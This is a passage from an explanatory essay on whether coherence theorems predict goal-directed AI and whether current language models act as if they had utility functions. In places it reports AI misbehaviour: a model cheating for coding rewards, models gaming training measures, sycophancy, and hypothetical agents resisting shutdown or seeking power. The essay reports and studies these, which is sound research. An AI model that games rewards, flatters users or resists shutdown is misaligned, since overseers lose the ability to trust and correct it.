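The same construction undermines the argument from exploitation. The fruit trader's victim suffered a sure loss only because the example assumed that it cared about nothing but its final fruit and its money. Without such an assumption, no series of trades can prove that an agent has lost anything by its own standards.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo explored this problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) by comparing two kinds of outcome. A world-state is a snapshot of the universe at one instant, and a world-trajectory is the universe's whole course over time. Suppose a traveller, like the system in Arbital's taxi example, spends $150 going round three cities. If outcomes are trajectories, she may prefer those that contain a round trip. If outcomes are states, she seems to have paid $150 to get back to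 where she was.

No theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and many reasonable goals concern trajectories. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a single snapshot whether she had succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song does not want to play only the last note and falsely believe he played the rest. Ngo thinks almost all people care to some extent about how a result comes about, as they do when they follow moral rules. A limit on the time or resources an AI service may use is also a condition on trajectories.

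Restricting outcomes to states doesn't fully solve the problem either. The traveller comes home slightly older and with new memories, so she never returns to the same state. Someone can consistently refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, because accepting the second offer leads to a state that includes a memory of having refused the first. People ignore such differences, just as they ignore the exact timing of rustling leaves, but the axioms allow an agent to care about these details a great deal.

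The exploitation argument therefore needs a rule about which differences between outcomes count. If all of them count, no behaviour could reveal a violation, so the exploitability premise is empty. If only a few count, money pumps work as described, but only against agents that care about nothing except those few things. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective and leaves room for the goals people actually have. He later lost confidence in the details of his two definitions but stood by the broad point.

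### When it helps to assume a goal

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. The twitching robot maximises a utility function, but nobody can use that function to predict the next twitch, because writing the function down requires already knowing the twitches.

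The best way to predict a system could mean the one that takes the least work. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually much quicker to ask which move would help it win. The best way could also mean the shortest program that makes the prediction. A program that predicts the robot only has to print "twitch" again and again. Another program could model the whole world, compare the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one whose consequences match what the robot does, but it would be longer and no more accurate. Fernandez adds that changing the programming language alters these comparisons of length by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues' test for telling agents from devices uses a similar idea.

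Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical knowledge have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This reply works against the first version of the proposal, which depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the second, because a short program for predicting a laptop's behaviour would probably not refer to goals.

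Another reader raised a problem with both versions. Finding out whether a system is best predicted as a maximiser requires predicting its behaviour and comparing it with what many possible maximisers would do. Anyone who could do that could probably check directly whether the system would deceive people.

Fernandez's definition gives the word "maximiser" some content, but applying it to advanced AI requires assuming that goals will be the best guide to what such systems do. Fernandez expects this to hold for most systems more intelligent than people, but leaves the argument for later. Shah thought the proposal was compatible with his view, since he had wanted people to base their warnings on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation.

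### Counting only resources

Wentworth thinks the triviality objection rests on a misunderstanding of what coherence theorems are about. In his view, they concern utility functions over particular things, measured against a resource such as money, which he calls a "measuring stick" of utility. Amounts of the resource spent on different decisions must add up, and having more of it must be better if all else is equal.

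The agent that lost money to the fruit trader might still be maximising a utility function over its history of trades. But if more money is better, no utility function over fruit alone fits its trades, because it could have had the same apple and three more pence.

This restriction assumes that AI systems will want resources and won't care how they spend them. In defence, Wentworth argues that the systems worth worrying about steer the world into a narrow range of states, and that money or energy helps with almost any aim of that kind. He presents this as an intuitive argument, not a mathematical one. The restriction also creates a problem for Omohundro, who starts from the claim that AI systems will maximise utility and infers that they will seek resources. If that claim makes predictions only about systems that already want resources, the inference is close to circular.

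Nobody has a general test for what counts as a resource, either. Wentworth asks what program could pick out the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. In familiar cases, the resources are often obvious. A bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, for example, and one reviewer of Shah's essay expected coherence theorems to yield testable predictions about its behaviour. Shah agreed that the theorems can be informative about a particular system, but objected to applying them to a machine when all we know is that it is intelligent.

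### Counting only final results

*A simple toy coherence theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, shows what happens when an agent's utility depends only on its state at a fixed final time. Nothing in the setting is random, so the agent's current state and action fully determine its next state.

Suppose a robot is in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a cellar, and always stays in the room where it starts. Every minute it could move to any other room, and its utility depends only on which room it is in at midnight. When it starts in the kitchen, it could have ended up in the hall, so its behaviour is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. When it starts in the hall, the same reasoning requires the hall to be at least as good as the kitchen. The same applies to the cellar, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all three rooms have the same utility, in which case any other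 behaviour would be optimal too.

For the general proof, let V(S, t) be the highest final utility that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that it can reach in one step.

An optimal agent always moves to an available state with the highest V. If it chooses A over B from one starting point and B over A from another, A and B must have equal values, so the final states it would reach from them must have equal utilities. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy fits only a constant utility function over final states if and only if a chain of such ties links every final state.

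So some behaviour maximises no interesting utility function of this kind, and the proof doesn't rely on a trader or a money pump. It also extends to roughly optimal agents, since the ties then become near-ties. But the theorem excludes very little. For example, a robot that left the cellar whenever it started there, and otherwise stayed put, would maximise a utility function that gives the cellar 0 and the other rooms 1. The proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. And if the agent can earn utility along the way, any policy is optimal for some non-constant set of rewards, as with the twitching robot.

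Wentworth and Lorell expect the general lesson to hold despite these limits. Coherence places real constraints on a system that acts now to influence something much later. A system that breaks these constraints but still counts as a maximiser must be pursuing mainly short-term aims. The triviality objection therefore fails for systems that care only about results far in the future, but the theorem gives no reason to expect AI systems to be of this kind. Training that scores a system on later results may well produce such systems, but that claim needs its own evidence about training.

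### Simple utility functions and identical copies

Another restriction is to allow only simple utility functions. A system whose responses to different histories were all unrelated would have to store a separate response for every possible history. A camera with 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of three pictures, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So any machine people can build must follow a more compact rule.

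However, a compact rule need not be a goal. The twitching robot is easy to build, and a utility function that rewards it for twitching is hardly longer than a description of the robot. Simplicity rules out more if we assume the system is designed with an explicit utility function that it uses to choose. Shah expects such a system to be goal-directed in most cases, because a function that somebody or something has written out has to be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to describe recognisable goals.

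Observers could also consider what a system would have done in situations it never met. This is difficult with people, because each choice leaves them with new memories. With software, developers can start three identical copies from the same saved state. They could offer the first an apple or a banana, the second a banana or a carrot, and the third a carrot or an apple. If the copies chose the banana, the carrot and the apple, utilities that change over time could not explain these circular choices. To make them fit a utility function, one would have to say, for example, that a carrot offered with a banana is a different outcome from a carrot offered with an apple.

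The only extra assumption here, a fairly mild one, is that the system doesn't care what else was on offer. Shah accepted that expected utility theory is not empty when we know what a system would do in every situation it could face. But we can only learn that by studying a particular system, and the argument about AI was meant to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody has built yet.

### What knowledge of goals adds

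Ngo returned to the subject in a comment on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), which argues that coherence arguments imply that systems with weak goals are under pressure to develop stronger ones. He thinks the main gap is the lack of an explanation of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser, and that a stronger argument that AI systems will be coherent would not fill it.

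Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage. But a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism from the concept. Another participant replied that it would be a great advance to prove that hospitals should ration care as if patients had health points. Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors set priorities. He objects when people design AI systems by reasoning in terms of utilities, because they then neglect the concepts, instincts and desires that make up goals.

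Bales reaches a similar conclusion without giving up expected utility theory. He rejects the informativeness premise as it stands and argues that restoring it requires limits on the system's probabilities as well as its utilities. For example, Omohundro's chess robot could let its owner switch it off and still be maximising its expected number of wins, if it believed that it would win thousands of games afterwards. The prediction that the robot will resist therefore assumes that its beliefs roughly follow the evidence.

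Bales suggests two sources of evidence about utilities. If future systems descend from today's, research on current training methods may show what they are likely to pursue. More abstract reasoning might also help, for example if simple utility functions are easier to compute with. But the original argument was meant to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from minimal assumptions, and it now requires substantial knowledge of what such systems will pursue.

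Bales suggests that once people have that knowledge, it may be more informative than the formal model. He would keep expected utility theory as one model alongside game theory and informal ideas about goals. If a chess machine's goal counts every win equally, with no limit on when, where or how many, that goal gives it a reason to keep running and gather resources. A machine whose only goal was to finish tonight's game would have much less reason to do either, although both machines could satisfy all four axioms.

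## Do training, competition and self-modification push AI systems towards coherence?

Many people who doubt that advanced AI will satisfy all the axioms still expect something to push it in that direction. They are probably right, but the push is uneven. Reinforcement learning, customers and rival traders mostly penalise incoherence where it causes a loss in situations that actually arise. An AI system that redesigned its own preferences could make itself more coherent than these pressures would, but it might have good reasons not to.

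### Losses that somebody notices

Yudkowsky's version of the claim covers only wasteful habits that a system can remove "at a reasonable computational cost", in the words of Arbital. Perfect coherence would take far more computation. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 40 per cent. They then ask how likely it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true. The system had not thought of this lemma before, and it would make the statement easy to prove, so the system answers 50 per cent. The answers conflict, because two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. To avoid every such conflict, the system would have to think of every useful lemma before answering anything.

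The entry also acknowledges some exceptions. Training could produce a very capable system without removing one kind of incoherence, although the system would then also have to leave that incoherence uncorrected. Some inconsistencies may do so little damage that fixing them would not justify even a tiny amount of computation. Developers might also run fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent the resulting system from changing itself. Yudkowsky has estimated a 75 per cent chance that an AI system powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

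In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai described three ways the claim could be false. One is that no training process covers every situation, so a system may behave incoherently in unfamiliar ones. Dai allowed that very varied training might produce a system that explicitly maximises expected utility and keeps doing so in unfamiliar situations, where its utility function could be hard to predict.

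Developers might also train systems to use little computation, which the researcher Eric Drexler had suggested as a safety measure. When computation is expensive, putting up with some waste often costs less than working out how to avoid it. But Dai expected computation to become very cheap. Developers who still treated it as expensive for the sake of safety would then lose ground to the first competitor who did not.

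The remaining possibility Dai raises is that developers want an incoherent system. For example, Peter Eckersley proposed handling moral uncertainty by choosing at random which moral theory governs each decision. Such a system might not stay incoherent. The part in charge of one decision could use that decision to rewrite the whole system in its own favour, or several parts could agree to merge, like the pizza-sharers who gave up their vetoes.

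### An incoherent agent's reasons to change

Grace argues more generally that incoherent agents have reasons to reform themselves. She was answering Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In her view, this shows only that coherence rules out no behaviour, while predictions about AI depend on which behaviours it makes more likely. A system can also look coherent from outside when its preferences conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because they disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, but they will probably settle their argument and drive off.

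Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently from one offer to the next, its preference for saving money gives it a reason to change. Its makers and users have a similar reason to change it.

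Grace expects agents that become more coherent to keep preferences close to those they started with. If an agent hasn't settled whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls, fifteen, or something in between, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less effort, like a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness, and at least weakly towards danger.

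The pressure towards coherence may still be too weak to matter. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it detects its incoherence, faces a realistic loss large enough to deserve attention, and can alter its preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to change, when it could instead conclude that losing the money was good because every trade was good. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though Grace notes that computers sometimes do quickly what took evolution a very long time.

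In the discussion of Grace's post, Shah said he had been disputing a different step, the claim that intelligence alone implies even weak goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time. He questioned, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. He agreed that an agent with weak goals has reason to develop stronger ones, although he didn't know how strong this effect was.

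Ngo objects that nobody has explained what makes a real system a coherent maximiser. Here, that objection depends on what Grace means by internal preferences. Her closest attempt at a definition, in a footnote, identifies them by a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's original point applies to it too. This is a serious problem for a general theory of reform. It matters less for the gym assistant, because its makers know they want it to save the user's money and can correct it without a theory of its preferences.

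### What is immunity worth?

Bales compares what an agent gains from immunity to money pumps with what it gives up to get it. An exploitable preference usually does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. If an agent has circular preferences over rare minerals, for instance, only someone with access to those minerals can exploit it. An agent can also suffer a loss through chance events, but it needs only limited protection against these.

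An agent that is immune to money pumps can still be exploited in other ways. Fraud, threats and trading on better information can all work against an agent that satisfies every axiom. However, Bales notes that adversaries who obtained an AI system's source code might find its weaknesses more easily, which would make immunity more valuable.

Making a system immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities. Improving a trading system's understanding of financial markets, for example, might do more good than making its preferences consistent. Immunity also takes computation. If a system describes the world with 20 yes-or-no facts, it has about a million possible states to consider, and with 40 facts it has about a trillion. Even an agent that only acts as if it had calculated all the expected utilities must somehow have solved the same problem. A coarser description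 reduces the computation but leaves out detail, and approximations leave some incoherence.

Bales also observes that some successful institutions are exploitable in principle, such as company boards whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and democracies in which successive governments rank policies differently. Greater intelligence might make coherence harder, since finer distinctions create more opportunities for conflict. Many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, while people violate them in various ways. Bales presents these observations as suggestive rather than decisive.

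He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits. But he thinks optimisation may still push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems right, since developers can often fix a common and harmful mistake with little effort.

### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards coherence within its training tasks, because it scores everything with a number. A policy that earns the highest possible average reward on those tasks is a maximiser, and one that wastes reward by going in circles scores lower. But the reward affects only the choices that come up in training, and choices in different tasks may never be compared.

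Suppose coding tasks teach a model to spend up to $2 on computing to save its user an hour, and research tasks teach it to spend no more than 50 cents. The model then spends $20 to save ten hours on a coding project, but refuses to spend $10 to save ten hours on a research project. The opposite choices would have saved the user the same ten hours for $10 less. If no training episode includes both kinds of task, the reward never reflects this waste.

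*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a trained system as a collection of computations that gain influence when they lead to rewarded behaviour. In this model, very different motives can earn the highest reward. A system might want reward for its own sake, or it might want long-term power and seek reward to keep its influence. Or it might have a "kludge" of narrow motives, such as passing tests when coding and pleasing the user in conversation. Some parts of a kludge can be fixed habits with no goal. Anthropic researchers found that one experimental model tried to cheat to get rewards in coding but behaved well in chat.

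Varied training works against a patchwork of narrow motives. On a new kind of task, a narrow motive may not apply, while a general one can already favour the rewarded action, so training strengthens it. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model may do well with a separate motive for each. Training also usually stops well short of the best possible policy. For example, many models probably never learn certain ways of cheating that would earn more reward, because they don't happen to try them.

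Rewarding correct answers also does little to shape how a model reaches them. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that models could game their training measures by guessing the final answer or making their output as long as possible.

Developers also train directly for some kinds of consistency. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) describe methods for training a model to behave the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. They expect longer tasks to add pressure towards coherence, because a model that meets repeated setbacks must judge how well it is doing and whether to persist, change approach or ask for help. When several agents work together, each also needs to be predictable enough for the others to plan around it. However, current models' personas drift over long conversations and tasks.

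Other training methods score a model's answers to many prompts together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the probability that a reference model assigns to a whole pattern of behaviour. Training for this can discourage conflicts between answers that would each look fine alone, but this kind of coherence is different from satisfying the axioms. A reference model trained on human writing might assign high probability to people's usual choices in Allais's problem, which violate the axioms. A model could also answer every rewording of a question in the same way and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

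### Customers and rival traders

Customers mainly push AI systems to adopt their preferences. Grace imagines an assistant that values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences may be coherent, but a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will want to change the assistant if it buys one for $15. Customers whose own preferences are inconsistent may reward a system that shares them. Similarly, training on human judgements can amplify raters' biases and lead to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). So customers reward coherence only as far as it suits them, and in choices whose results they see.

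Levine expects market competition to favour agents that resemble maximisers. But competition between traders can also protect an incoherent agent. If one trader charges the agent a penny for each swap, a rival can charge half a penny, and so on until the fee barely covers the cost of trading.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, showed that competitive markets protect consumers with a wide range of unusual preferences from many forms of exploitation, including some that a monopolist could carry out. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that sure losses become plausible when trading is costly, but only for agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. Both versions concern preferences that change over time, so they don't cover every violation of the axioms. They suggest that markets push agents towards coherence less strongly where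 traders compete and trading costs are low. Even where the pressure is strong, it affects only the preferences that traders can find and exploit.

Selection among copies of an agent can even favour copies that don't maximise their own chance of reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of copies that must each choose, in every generation, between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20 per cent. The rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation, and only copies that choose it reproduce.

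A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. If each copy instead chooses the task with a probability of 80 per cent, its chance of success falls to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If a share f of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves k descendants, the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

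k × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2.

The population grows fastest when f, the share of copies that choose the task, is 0.8. With two descendants per successful copy, it then grows by about 21 per cent per generation, compared with about 5 per cent when f is 0.95 and no growth when the copies split evenly.

The population maximises its long-run growth, although no copy maximises its own chance of reward. This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk and on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. Selection in this model can also prepare agents for only one environment. If only the task ever earns a reward, selection favours copies that always choose it, and such a population dies out once it enters an environment that sometimes rewards the rule instead.

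### An AI that redesigns AI

Omohundro pointed out that a system that can rewrite itself need not wait for a loss before it changes. Of these pressures, self-redesign therefore has the best chance of affecting every choice a system could face, including choices that never came up in training. It is also hard to predict. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model left out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI systems' motives. It also notes that current systems tend to fail in very long contexts, where their errors often accumulate.

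Bales points out that building a more coherent successor has a cost of its own. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and cares which of them comes about regardless of who brings it about. If its successor is to have a strict ranking of the three, that ranking must reverse at least one of these preferences. The three rankings that reverse only one are:

| Successor's ranking, best first | Preference it reverses | Swap it will pay for against its designer's wishes |
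|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | C for A |
| B, C, A | A over B | A for B |
| C, A, B | B over C | B for C |

Suppose the designer would pay up to five pence to have C instead of A, and it builds a successor with the first ranking. Each time the successor pays a penny to swap C for A, the designer counts a loss of six pence, one for the swap and five for having A instead of C. If the successor kept the circular preferences, a trader who charged a penny per swap could take three pence from it each time round the circle. So the designer does better by keeping the circular preferences if the unwanted swap would happen more than half as often as a full trip round the circle.

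The designer could instead build a successor that is indifferent between A, B and C, but that successor would never pay for a swap, even the right one. The designer could also pass on its circular preferences along with a rule against completing a money pump. If the designer cares only about what it holds itself, it has no reason to mind what its successor chooses.

Preferential gaps are easier to remove. Suppose the designer has a gap between A and B, and making either option a penny better or worse doesn't create a preference. Then it has no objection to a successor that pays a penny to swap B for A. The designer may have no particular reason to build such a successor, but if completing the successor's preferences makes it cheaper or simpler to build, the designer has no preference against doing so. This makes it harder to rule out that one of Thornley's neutral agents would build a successor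 that resists shutdown.

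## Do current language models behave as if they had a utility function?

When language models have to pick one of two outcomes, they mostly behave as if they had a utility function. A single utility function predicts most of a recent model's answers to a fixed set of such questions. But models often reverse a preference after someone makes one option slightly better, and in the most direct test so far, they worked no better when the work led to outcomes they preferred. Consistent answers, consistent values and motives that drive action are separate properties, and the evidence is strong only for consistent answers.

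### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first or the second.

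A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so no ordinary utility function fits its answers exactly. Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. A Thurstonian model supposes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

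P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched a model's answers, then checked how well these predicted answers they had held back.

The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or embedded them in unrelated computer code.

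The utilities that larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility. If a model gives $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, it should give a 50 per cent chance of $100 a utility of 0.5. The gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank with model size, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the outcome of the next US presidential election. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

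Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a cycle rate of half a per cent would give a trader about 100,000 cycles to look for. Many of these probably involve near-ties, where the model might answer differently next time, so a trader could not count on them.

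More capable models were not more coherent in every way, either. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and another sum later, it discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and larger models fitted this pattern more closely. Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of money that is t months away by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at about $940. If both payments are a year further off, it values them at about $450 and $540, so it prefers the $1,500, but once the year has passed it will prefer the $1,000. The experiment didn't test for such reversals, because one of the two payments was always immediate.

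### What a good fit can hide

The Thurstonian method treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption on seven models and four tasks. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking and the noise is the same for every outcome, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke this rule on every task, by more than such noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, as if a model used different rankings on different occasions.

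Mazeika and colleagues' version of the method can break the rule too, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The formula gives a 99 per cent chance of preferring A to B and a 62 per cent chance of preferring B to C, but only a 74 per cent chance of preferring A to C. So breaking the rule does not by itself refute their fit. The success of the mixtures is better evidence that one ranking is not enough.

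Pooling answers can also create an order that none of the original sets had. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether any ranking could represent models' moral choices. Most sets of choices gave only weak or unstable rankings. Combining a model's responses produced a transitive ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets.

For example, a model might rank three values A, C, B in one set of choices and B, A, C in a second. In a third set, it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a circle. Two of the three sets favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour A over C, so the pooled ranking is A, B, C. This ranking is consistent even though the third set is not. The reverse can happen in a committee, where each member is consistent but the majority votes form a circle.

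Averaging over the order of the options also hides a bias towards particular letters. Mazeika and colleagues found that in close cases even leading models sometimes chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The researchers interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as 50–50 improved their predictions. But a trader who controls the order of the options could use the bias to steer the model's choice. A 50–50 result also doesn't show whether a model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

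No test of this kind can show that a model's preferences are complete, because the test doesn't allow "neither" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but models may answer decisively even when the preferences don't settle the question. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models reason about a set of incomplete preferences they are given. In one check, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", when the preferences left two bundles incomparable, though they got every matching question with a definite answer right. These weren't the models' own preferences, but the result makes a decisive answer weak evidence that a model's own preferences are complete.

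### Making an option slightly better

The usual way to detect a gap is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this on a large scale with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. One example in the researchers' instructions runs from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every step with the same 30 other statements, running 20 trials for each pair.

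For one ladder and one rival statement, the results form a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent pass this test. If the fifth figure were 48, the curve would fail, because the model would be choosing an improved version less often than the original. Across 16 set-ups, an average of only 59.5 per cent of curves passed. The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning:

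| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and in the GPT-5.4 family it mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and Mini did better than the full-size model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with it. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, although developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

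When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Their choices failed to follow the ladder's order only when they compared each step with an unrelated statement, and even then most curves rose overall and dipped only in places.

The pass rate is easy to misread. A curve that stays at zero passes because it never falls, even though no improvement changed the model's choices. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58 per cent of its curves had a statistically reliable trend, the smallest share of any model. A single dip from 50 to 48 per cent makes a curve fail but gives a trader nothing to exploit, because a money pump needs a full cycle, in which the model prefers the original to the rival, the rival to the improved version, and the improved version to the original.

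Some reversals may also come from preferential gaps, since a model that has to choose between options it cannot compare may pick either one, even after one of them is slightly improved. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the models were not choosing at random, but a model can make the same arbitrary choice each time.

Results differed by topic. With reasoning, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43 per cent of those about religion and 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but there were only four ladders about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom.

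### Investments, prices and gambles

Choices about money allow more precise tests. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to answer immediately with a single token (the word or part of a word that a model produces in one step).

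A language model gives every possible token a score u and picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If option A's score is 1 higher than option B's and τ is 1, the model picks A about 2.7 times as often as B. Economists use the same formula for consumers whose utilities include random noise, so the scores can serve as utilities for any one question. This holds for every language model automatically, much as any behaviour fits some utility function. What can be tested is whether the scores stay put when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

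The models' rankings were stable, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 is perfect. But moving an option to another place in the list could change how much the model valued it. Adding a third portfolio that no sensible investor would choose could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. Such changes affected which option the model chose only when the options were closely matched. This sensitivity to irrelevant options is different from breaking the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures only whether a model answered with one of the options on the menu.

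Unstable strength of preference matters more when a model has to name a price. If someone would pay $40 more for flight A than for flight B, and $30 more for B than for C, they should pay about $70 more for A than for C. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to make such judgements about flights, flats and hotels on a person's behalf. The answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise faithfully. The models were representing someone else's preferences, though, and their own may be more or less consistent.

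All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's experiment avoided risk to some degree, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a certain $25. The agent would therefore take a certain $30 over the gamble. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the expected amount of money, would turn down any certain amount below $50, the gamble's average payout.

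*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral. Models chose between a gamble with an even chance of winning 20 counters or nothing and a guaranteed number of counters between 5 and 15. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount at which it stops choosing the gamble. The gamble pays 10 counters on average, but because the offers were in whole counters, a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

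Answers also became steadier. When the researchers repeated the same question, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.002 counters for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. A larger standard deviation means less stable answers, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text calls it more stable than the others. Opus 5's switching point also moved by about 1.5 counters depending on whether the certain amounts appeared together or one at a time.

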